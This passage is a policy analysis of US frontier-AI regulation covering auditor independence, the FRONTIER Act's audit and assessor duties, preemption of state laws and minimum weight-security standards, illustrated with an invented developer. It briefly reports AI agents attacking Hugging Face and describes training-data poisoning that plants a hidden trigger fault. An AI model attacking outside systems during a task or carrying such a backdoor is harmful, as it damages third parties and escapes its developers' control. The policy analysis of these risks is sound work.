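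Strict independence rules make the shortage somewhat worse, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. AB 1405's 12-month limit is a sensible compromise because it excludes former employees only if their old job materially involved the subject of the audit. A former Larkfield researcher could therefore audit a competitor immediately.

The Government Operations Agency estimated that it would need $5 million to $10 million a year to administer a July 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small research group might decide not to register. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and does not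 forbid the state from subsidising them.

The companies Illinois covers should be able to afford the audits. Nobody has yet carried out an Illinois audit, but a hypothetical price of $2 million would be less than half a per cent of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue.

### Giving an outsider access to secrets

An auditor who learns how Larkfield guards its weights becomes a target for bribery or hacking. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their networks. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditor a summary.

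The first method seems good enough for most security audits, since the auditor can inspect logs and try to break in without taking a copy of the weights. The second is less reassuring because, if the company supplies the AI system that writes the summary, the auditor has to trust the company again. METR also found AI agents often unreliable when it used them to read transcripts at OpenAI.

California's law creates a risk of its own by requiring registered auditors to keep their reports, and whatever documents are needed to show the basis of their results, for at least ten years. The records of a security audit could describe every weakness the auditor found. Some of those descriptions would still be useful to an attacker years later, especially if the company had not fixed the weaknesses. An earlier draft of AB 1405 restricted the disclosure of confidential information, but the final text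 has no such rule and leaves the matter to contracts and other laws. The state could reduce the risk by setting security requirements for these records.

These concerns favour a few well-protected auditors over a large open market, which conflicts with the aim of building auditing capacity quickly. They are not a good reason to refuse outside scrutiny altogether.

### Models released between audits

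Suppose an auditor approves Larkfield's security in December 2028. In February the company moves its weights to a new data centre, and in March it releases a model from there. The audit report still on its website describes a building the company no longer uses.

Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews and automated monitoring between periodic audits. They also want the report to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so the finding about weight security would lapse automatically if the weights were moved.

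This answers the objection fairly well, but it requires a closer and more expensive relationship between company and auditor. Someone must also tell the public when a finding has lapsed. If Larkfield alone decided whether the move was important enough to report, it could keep advertising the December result. California's proposal for continuous assessment by IVOs would help because the IVO would itself learn of the move and could inform the regulator.

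### Who picks and pays the auditor

Both California laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. They forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to report favorably. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December conference that his state was considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to avoid this conflict of interest.

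The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputation on every set of accounts they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example partly undermines the argument, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from signing. The risk also deters careless audits only if outsiders eventually discover the mistakes, and they may never do so when the most important findings are redacted.

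The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator, which required certain industrial plants to submit pollution audits. The plants normally chose and paid their auditors.

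The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, several rules changed at once. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of the plants, repeated the measurements and compared the results. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

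Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

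This is strong evidence that paid auditors can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that better incentives can make them more honest. It is weaker evidence for any single reform, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. A state that adopted only central payment might not see the same improvement.

The method also suited pollution better than it suits AI. A particulate reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can check it by measuring the same chimney. A second auditor could likewise recheck a sample of Larkfield's approval records. But two honest experts could disagree about whether the company's defences would stop a criminal gang, so different conclusions would not show that either had lied. Random assignment is less effective when there are only a few developers and a few qualified auditors, because the same pairs would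 soon work together again.

Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the plants had a pollution limit to meet. If an honest auditor confirmed that Brindle, Larkfield's careless competitor, followed its own weak security plan, Brindle would have no legal reason to improve.

Fees are only part of the pressure on AI auditors. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, yet Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. An auditor paid from a public fund would feel the same pressure if the company could still refuse it access next time. Having the state assign auditors would help only if those auditors also had a legal right of access.

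The November report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accounting firms of American public companies. Such a body could carry out random repeat checks like those in Gujarat, which an auditor could not avoid by keeping its client happy. AB 1405 gives California's agency the narrower power to investigate a registered auditor after someone files a complaint.

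## July to December 2026: federal bills and the earliest date for a national duty

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year, and the very largest to hire a federally licensed assessor as well. This would combine two state approaches nationally. Illinois will require audits but won't license the auditors, while California will register auditors but leave audits optional. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on some of the same subjects.

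Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December, and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the new Congress enacted the same text on 1 March 2027, developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire their first auditor, two months after the audit duty starts in Illinois.

### Whom the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Any company that has trained or begun to train one has a few basic duties. Two higher tiers depend on what the company and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous three years.

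| Tier | Revenue in three years | AI development spending in three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

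The bill would cover a well-funded startup much sooner than California's law, which sets its upper tier by revenue alone. Spending is probably better evidence than revenue that a company can build a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed using spending. But a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an auditor, even if its staff used a very capable model every day.

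The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with half as many operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

### What a large developer would have to do

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has spent $3 billion on AI in three years, which puts it in the middle tier. It would have to publish a report at or before each release, much as California requires. Within a year of enactment it would also have to register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a framework, and retain an independent auditor. Registration means filing names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating a frontier model without registering would be up to $10,000 a day, ten times the Illinois penalty.

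The audit clause closely follows the one in Illinois, including the developer's right to forbid note-taking. The federal auditor would have a clearer right to question staff and examine systems, but would check only compliance with the framework. The Illinois auditor also checks the release reports and compliance with the ban on false statements.

Larkfield could redact sensitive findings in the published report. One clause would require it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, but another would give the department access only to the redacted version. If the first clause prevails, federal officials would see findings about weak defences that a developer can withhold from Illinois. Larkfield could owe up to $1 million for each violation of these rules, with each day counted separately, so ignoring its own framework for a month could cost it about $30 million.

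The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also have to report a loss of control over a model. California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but this duty would probably have covered it. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that agents that stay on its own computers remain under control even when they attack someone else's.

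### Whether the bill fixes a security level

The bill requires only that a framework include information about how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights", and it specifies no security level. Brindle, Larkfield's careless competitor, could comply with that clause by describing its password system.

The Commerce Department might be able to add a required security level. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" that address weight security. On a broad reading, the Under Secretary could make Brindle's password system unlawful by requiring every framework to protect weights against a criminal syndicate, which is roughly RAND's SL3.

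A company could answer that the Under Secretary may decide only what the document has to discuss, because the bill requires information about security rather than any particular result. It could also argue that the section on frameworks lists its own requirements and does not require developers to meet the department's. In 2024, federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a company challenging an SL3 rule would have a reasonable chance of winning. Congress could resolve the question by adding a sentence that expressly allows the department to set levels of protection.

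### How an assessor would judge the largest developers

The compliance auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises. A very large developer must also hire an IVO to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if they reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

A model could pass this test despite poor security. Suppose Larkfield grows into the top tier and its newest model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits, with a 1 in 100 chance that thieves will steal the weights and use them to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. Suppose another $20 million of security would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. That would avert $900 million of expected damage, but Larkfield could pass without spending it, because the test compares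 total benefits with total risk and does not require cheap safeguards. The Under Secretary could partly correct this through the minimum requirements for assessments, which the department must also write under the bill.

The reporting procedure is stronger than the test. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the department and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield cannot ask for changes before the department sees it. Larkfield then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, it must report this within a week. This deals fairly well with a developer that moves its weights to a new building shortly after an audit.

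The bill does not expressly require Larkfield to carry out the recommendations. The department's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is unclear whether the developer or the assessor would have to take the corrective action.

Larkfield would choose its own IVO, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. To counter this, the bill would take away an IVO's licence if a model it verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives an IVO a reason to record the problems it finds in writing. But the bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

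### Emergency orders and release

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

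An order could depend on whether a developer has "specified safeguards or security measures". If the Secretary found that Larkfield stored its model weights so badly that a catastrophe was imminent, the department could suspend the model until the company moved the weights. That would be a binding federal security requirement, but it would apply to only one company and only in an emergency.

Anthropic complained in June that the directive against Fable 5 gave no detailed reasons. Under the bill, a final order would have to state its factual basis, and any order would have to set out the conditions for lifting it and describe any sufficient fix. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this procedure as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds,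 so the bill might not have prevented the June directive, which relied on export controls.

None of this makes an audit a condition of release. In April 2028 Larkfield could release a model before its first audit was finished. Even a very large developer would not need its IVO's approval. The nearest thing to a barrier is a referral rule. An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could then block the release.

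### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. They split up the package because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The provisions on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

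| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size tiers | Revenue over $50 million or $500 million in the previous year | Revenue and AI spending over three years |
| Compliance audit | Every six months, by a licensed IVO | Every year, by any competent independent auditor |
| Judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers | Very large developers only |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
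| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised for three years | A new Under Secretary, with no stated budget |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Limit on state law | Three years | No end date |

Larkfield, in the middle tier, would have an easier time under the July bill, because nobody would assess whether its weight security was good enough. The companies most likely to build the riskiest models would still face that assessment, and every developer would have to report incidents faster.

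The July bill lacks the budget in the June draft, which authorised about ten times CAISI's present budget. This may matter more than it seems, because the bill creates an office that must write several sets of rules in 180 days, license assessors and review incident reports, but the only developer fees it provides for are to cover the cost of registration. The June draft also called for a report on the security of model weights and data centres, which could have helped the drafters of a later standard.

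### The earliest dates

Most of the bill's deadlines run from the day of enactment.

| Step | If enacted on 15 December 2026 | If enacted on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Release reports, emergency powers and the limit on state law | 15 December 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Rules for frameworks and IVOs, and a channel for incident reports | By 13 June 2027 | By 28 August 2027 |
| Frameworks, registration and the first compliance auditor | By 15 December 2027 | By 1 March 2028 |
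| IVO assessments, if the department licenses the first IVO on the day its rules are due | By 13 June 2028 | By 28 August 2028 |

The federal audit duty could therefore start in 2027 only if Congress passed the bill and the president signed it before the end of 2026. Some other duties could begin in 2027 even if the bill became law that year. A developer releasing a model in April 2027 would need a release report, and by September it would probably have to report incidents.

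The deadline for frameworks and audits does not depend on the department finishing its rules, but the date for IVO assessments does, because it falls a year after the department first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take a client. If the department wrote its rules late, or found no applicant independent enough, very large developers could wait years for their first assessment. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, so Congress would at least learn of a shortage.

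The first compliance audit might also cover only a few weeks of compliance unless the auditor waited, because Larkfield could publish its framework and sign a contract with an auditor on the same day.

### What section 9 would do to state laws

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, decide what AI they buy and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, could probably continue.

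If "new" refers to obligations that states create after the federal law, the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such requirements, which suggests that it covers existing laws. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the federal package to replace the three laws.

If it does replace them, the bill would leave a gap, because its limit on state law would take effect immediately while developers would have a year to write a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer punish Larkfield from that day for breaking its framework, and for up to a year no American law would require Larkfield to have one. The Illinois audit duty would never take effect. Congress could easily close the gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin.

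A state law that set a minimum level of security does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so California could perhaps still require SL3 for model weights. It could not require an outside audit to prove compliance, because section 9 covers any assessment of a developer's precautions "by a person other than its developer". That wording might also bar inspections by state officials. California would then mostly have to rely on companies' own statements that they met the standard.

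On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that uses "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides only state laws that protect the public less. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she has not released the full text. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline.

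Illinois would be a harder case because its audit covers more of a developer's duties, while the federal one gives the auditor a clearer right to question staff. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who decides what is "more protective" among the open issues.

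Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, offered a simpler approach at the Washington conference on 1 December. Keith reports that Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict rules deal with direct contradictions. A court would then ask only whether a company can obey both the state and federal laws, without having to rank them. Larkfield could comply with the Illinois and federal audit clauses by giving one auditor both the wider task and the wider access.

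### The fight over preemption

On 1 July 2025 the Senate rejected a much broader limit on state law, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, supporters of preemption have twice failed to attach it to unrelated legislation and have considered adding it to a package of children's online safety bills.

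President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Butler pointed out, so the strategy depends on winning lawsuits and on states changing their laws under pressure. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI. The new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to EPIC.

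The administration has also opposed individual bills. In February it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

Obernolte wants a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. When he and Trahan introduced their bill, she also praised "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Four months later she proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not accepted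 the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The technology trade group CCIA argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its economist attributes $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is very weak evidence about laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, also worries about small businesses having to follow different rules in each state. That concern is reasonable for age checks or chatbots, which he discussed at the conference, but small businesses do not usually train models with 10^26 operations.

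A more relevant argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Larkfield is no more secure for describing its defences in three formats. This supports requiring the same paperwork in every state, but it does not show that the national rule should be weaker than the strictest state's.

Many state lawmakers oppose preemption. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in lawsuits to overturn state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December conference, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies to it even more strongly. He also said that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave subjects such as children's safety and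 fraud to the states. Section 9 makes a similar division, and it would probably block much of the frontier bill he plans to reintroduce in Utah.

OpenAI wants national standards but has also asked California to strengthen its law. Section 9 might stop California from passing the parts of a stronger law that cover disclosure or outside checks. A federal floor would fit OpenAI's request better, but the company might then have to follow different rules in different states.

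The software association BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the trade union federation AFL-CIO criticised its preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." The sponsors have since narrowed the range of subjects on which the bill would limit state law, but they have also removed the limit's end date.

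### Rival bills and the November elections

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter rule in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test frontier models and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would forbid developers to release a model without taking part in the tests. A developer that broke the ban would owe at least $1 million a day. A bad result would not by itself block a release, and the bill sets no level of security for the developer's own copy of the weights.

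Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a bill closer to what the White House wants. It would combine preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). In the framework it published on 20 March, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. The FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking power to an office inside an existing department, and only for frontier models, so it may or may not satisfy the administration.

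In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Trahan now needs Republican votes in the House less, so the next version of the bill is more likely to set a federal floor. According to the Politico report, she would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

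She still needs some Republicans elsewhere. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Democrats would be four short. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, assuming everyone voted, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 senators from outside the Democrats' own ranks. Trump's December 2025 order asked Congress for a national standard that would "forbid" conflicting state laws. A federal floor would let stricter state laws stand, so it may make the bill harder to enact even though it would help it pass the House.

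Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation to help write AI bills. A narrower bill that required audits without overriding state law might therefore attract more votes, but overriding state law is the main thing that Obernolte and the technology industry want from a federal law.

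States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. If more states pass frontier laws, that would strengthen the argument for replacing a patchwork of state laws with a federal one, but it would also give more officials a reason to resist preemption.

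### Every duty and its start date

The dates for the FRONTIER Act below assume that Congress enacts the July text on 1 March 2027.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Start | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework; report certain incidents | California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Keep models and their infrastructure adequately secure | EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes, for models offered in the EU |
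| Publish and follow a more detailed framework; report incidents | New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Publish release reports; report incidents | Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year | Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Register before offering compliance audits | California, AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | Yes, for auditors |
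| Seek designation as an IVO | California, SB 813 | Application rules due 1 May 2027 | No |
| Give CAISI access for testing | Agreements with five developers | First agreements in August 2024 | No |
| Share models with strong hacking ability before release | Executive Order 14409 | August 2026 | No |
| Keep internal controls and have an outsider assess them | White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No |
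| Meet the Pentagon's AI security framework | 2026 defence authorization act | Once it is in a supplier's contract | Yes, for that supplier |
| Publish release reports; obey emergency orders | FRONTIER Act | 1 March 2027 | Only if enacted |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | FRONTIER Act | By 28 August 2027 | Only if enacted |
| Register, follow a framework and hire a compliance auditor every year | FRONTIER Act | By 1 March 2028 | Only if enacted |
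| Hire a licensed IVO, for very large developers | FRONTIER Act | One year after the first suitable IVO licence | Only if enacted |
| Disclose and audit AI development that involves few people | Trahan's planned revision | No date | Only if enacted |
| Take part in federal testing before release | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No date | Only if enacted |
| Meet state security standards, with continuous assessment by IVOs | California's November recommendations | No date | Only if enacted |

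## Should the law set a minimum level of security?

California, New York and Illinois let each frontier developer decide how well to protect its model weights, and the FRONTIER Act might do the same. A binding minimum would give the government part of that decision. A minimum makes sense only if developers tend to choose too little security on their own and officials can write and enforce a rule that improves on their choices.

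### Who bears the cost of a theft

Mitch and colleagues, the RAND team that studied security rules in other industries, compare AI developers with chemical plants and nuclear reactors. A company may have too little reason to prevent a security failure that would mostly hurt outsiders.

To use invented figures, suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could spend $150 million on security to cut the chance that someone steals its newest model from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost Larkfield $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for example through criminals using the model to attack hospitals and banks.

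| | Loss from a theft | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 2% | Expected gain from the spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $2 billion | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Everyone else | $20 billion | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |
| Total | $22 billion | $1.1 billion | $440 million | $660 million |

Larkfield declines to spend $150 million on security because it would gain only $60 million. For society as a whole, the benefit would be more than four times the cost. Even perfect security would be worth only $100 million to Larkfield.

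The result depends most on the harm to outsiders. With the other figures unchanged, the spending is worthwhile for society only if a theft would cost others more than $3 billion. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little history from which to estimate this harm. Someone who expects thieves to do only minor damage with a stolen model can therefore accept the argument's logic and still oppose a standard.

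The cost of the security measures must also include any research they slow down. If delays cost another $600 million, the total would be $750 million and Larkfield would be right to refuse. The Cato Institute (2025) similarly judges state and local AI rules by their opportunity cost, including products that companies never develop because of them.

The example also assumes that the measures work and that a thief who fails at Larkfield gives up. If the thief could take a similar model from Brindle, Larkfield's careless competitor, outsiders would gain little from Larkfield's spending. That weakens the case for Larkfield acting alone but strengthens the case for a rule that covers both companies.

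Even on these figures, the argument does not support the strictest possible security. If another $500 million cut the chance of theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected gain would be $220 million, so a law requiring that spending would cost more than it saved.

### What self-interest already achieves

Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, since a theft could drive away customers and damage their reputation. Mitch and colleagues add that many have the money and expertise to protect themselves without government help. The ratings reported in December, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's SL3, suggest that companies do quite a lot without an American minimum. But both had also signed the European code, so self-interest may not be the only reason for their level of security.

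How much a theft hurts the developer also depends on the thief. A criminal who sells access to a stolen model takes customers from Larkfield. A foreign intelligence service that uses the model in secret may cost Larkfield almost nothing, even if it does great damage to others. Self-interest therefore probably gives developers the least reason to defend against the most capable attackers. A legal standard would also be hardest to meet against these attackers.

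### Competition between developers

Mitch and colleagues also worry that developers racing to build more capable systems will see security as something that slows them down, especially if they believe their competitors are neglecting it. They cite former employees of leading AI companies who said the companies were lax about safety and security because they did not want to slow progress.

Suppose the security work in the example also delays Larkfield's model by a month, and that falling behind Brindle costs it $300 million in sales. Acting alone now costs Larkfield $450 million. But the lost sales are not a loss to society in the same way, because Brindle makes them instead. If a law requires both companies to do the work, neither falls behind the other, and Larkfield's cost returns to about $150 million. Anthropic made a similar point about competitors in February, when it explained why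 it had dropped its pledge to pause.

An American law would not bind developers in China, however, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give foreign competitors an advantage. That depends on how much a standard delays American developers. If a theft would give a foreign rival twelve months of progress, cutting the chance of theft by three percentage points would save about eleven days of America's lead on average. The standard would therefore protect the lead only if it caused a shorter delay than that. These figures are also invented, but they show why people who care mainly about staying ahead of China can disagree about security rules. A longer delay could still be worthwhile if the main worry is what a thief might do with the model.

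### Customers can't see the difference

A bank buying access to a model can compare prices and test the answers, but it can't inspect the server where the developer keeps the weights. If Larkfield and Brindle both advertise "industry-leading security", the bank has little reason to pay Larkfield more. Larkfield then can't recover its security spending through higher prices, even from customers who would pay more for better protection.

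The natural remedy is a certificate from someone the bank trusts, which companies can buy without any new law. But developers follow different standards. According to Mitch and colleagues, the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on a mixture of guidance from NIST, RAND, accountants, the NSA and others, which makes it hard for a customer to compare them.

This argument supports a common scale and outside checks more than a legal minimum. If an auditor rated Larkfield at SL3 and Brindle at SL1, the bank could make an informed choice between them, but it would still have little reason to consider the harm to outsiders.

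### Objections to a fixed standard

AEI objects that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a serious objection to rules about what a model can do or how a company should test it, but a weaker one to rules about basic security. Requiring multifactor login and limiting access to the weights to a few people will probably remain sensible however models change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer another partial answer by comparing AI companies with financial institutions, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. The government regulates financial institutions largely as companies instead of approving each product. Similarly, a security rule that applied to Larkfield's networks and staff would not need rewriting for every new model. It could also cover the techniques behind the models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that defining in advance which techniques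 need protection would be difficult and might itself reveal valuable secrets.

Some protections are still too new for a detailed rule. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 security measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found that the existing documents had gaps in new areas such as limits on outgoing data, monitoring of how people and software interact with the weights, and new hardware protections. A regulator could therefore take much of a basic standard from existing documents but would have to develop important parts of a stricter one.

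Another objection is that companies may concentrate on passing inspections instead of stopping thieves. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules can treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished the list. But a security manager who worked with the government's rules for classified information found their clarity helpful. Both could be right. A list is most useful to a company that lacks the basics, while a company with an expert security team might spend its time documenting old controls instead of looking for new weaknesses. The ratings reported in December suggest that the leading developers are closer to the second kind of company.

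The highest levels of security would also slow research. Mitch and colleagues point out that only US citizens can get formal security clearances, while AI research relies heavily on people born abroad. Some of the hardware that could protect weights while a model is running also hasn't been tested at the scale needed to train frontier models. These problems are a strong argument against requiring SL5 now, but a much weaker one against requiring SL2 or even SL3, because neither requires a developer to isolate its research completely or to hire only citizens.

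Fixed costs could give the largest companies an advantage. In the invented example, $150 million is 15 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 0.3 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development, would exempt most small companies, but the cost would still be a burden for a developer just above it. Thieves could also target the exempt companies, some of which might have model weights worth stealing. Government help with testing and staff vetting might lower the cost without exempting any companies.

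For companies that publish their weights, a standard could end at publication, since guarding public weights is pointless. But that would give a developer with weak security a new reason to publish, and publishing a dangerous model would be the worst possible result. Security before publication still matters because an intruder could tamper with the model or its training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which malicious training data makes a model malfunction when a particular event occurs later. Everyone who downloaded such a model would also get the hidden fault.

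### How security rules worked in other industries

Mitch and colleagues looked for evidence in existing American security rules. They count seven sets of rules, but their overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, other sensitive defence information, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards. They chose rules that differ in design and apply mainly to organisations outside government.

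The study does not compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones, and the team had too little public data on security to conclude which rules protect best. It is therefore better evidence about why standards fail than about how many thefts they prevent. The team interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security community, but few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

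The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the industry body that wrote them asked Congress for stronger powers. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress let the body penalise companies that broke the rules. This supports the case for a binding minimum. Electricity companies share a grid, so one company's failure can cut off its neighbours, whereas AI developers depend less on each other and may therefore be even less willing to discipline a careless competitor voluntarily.

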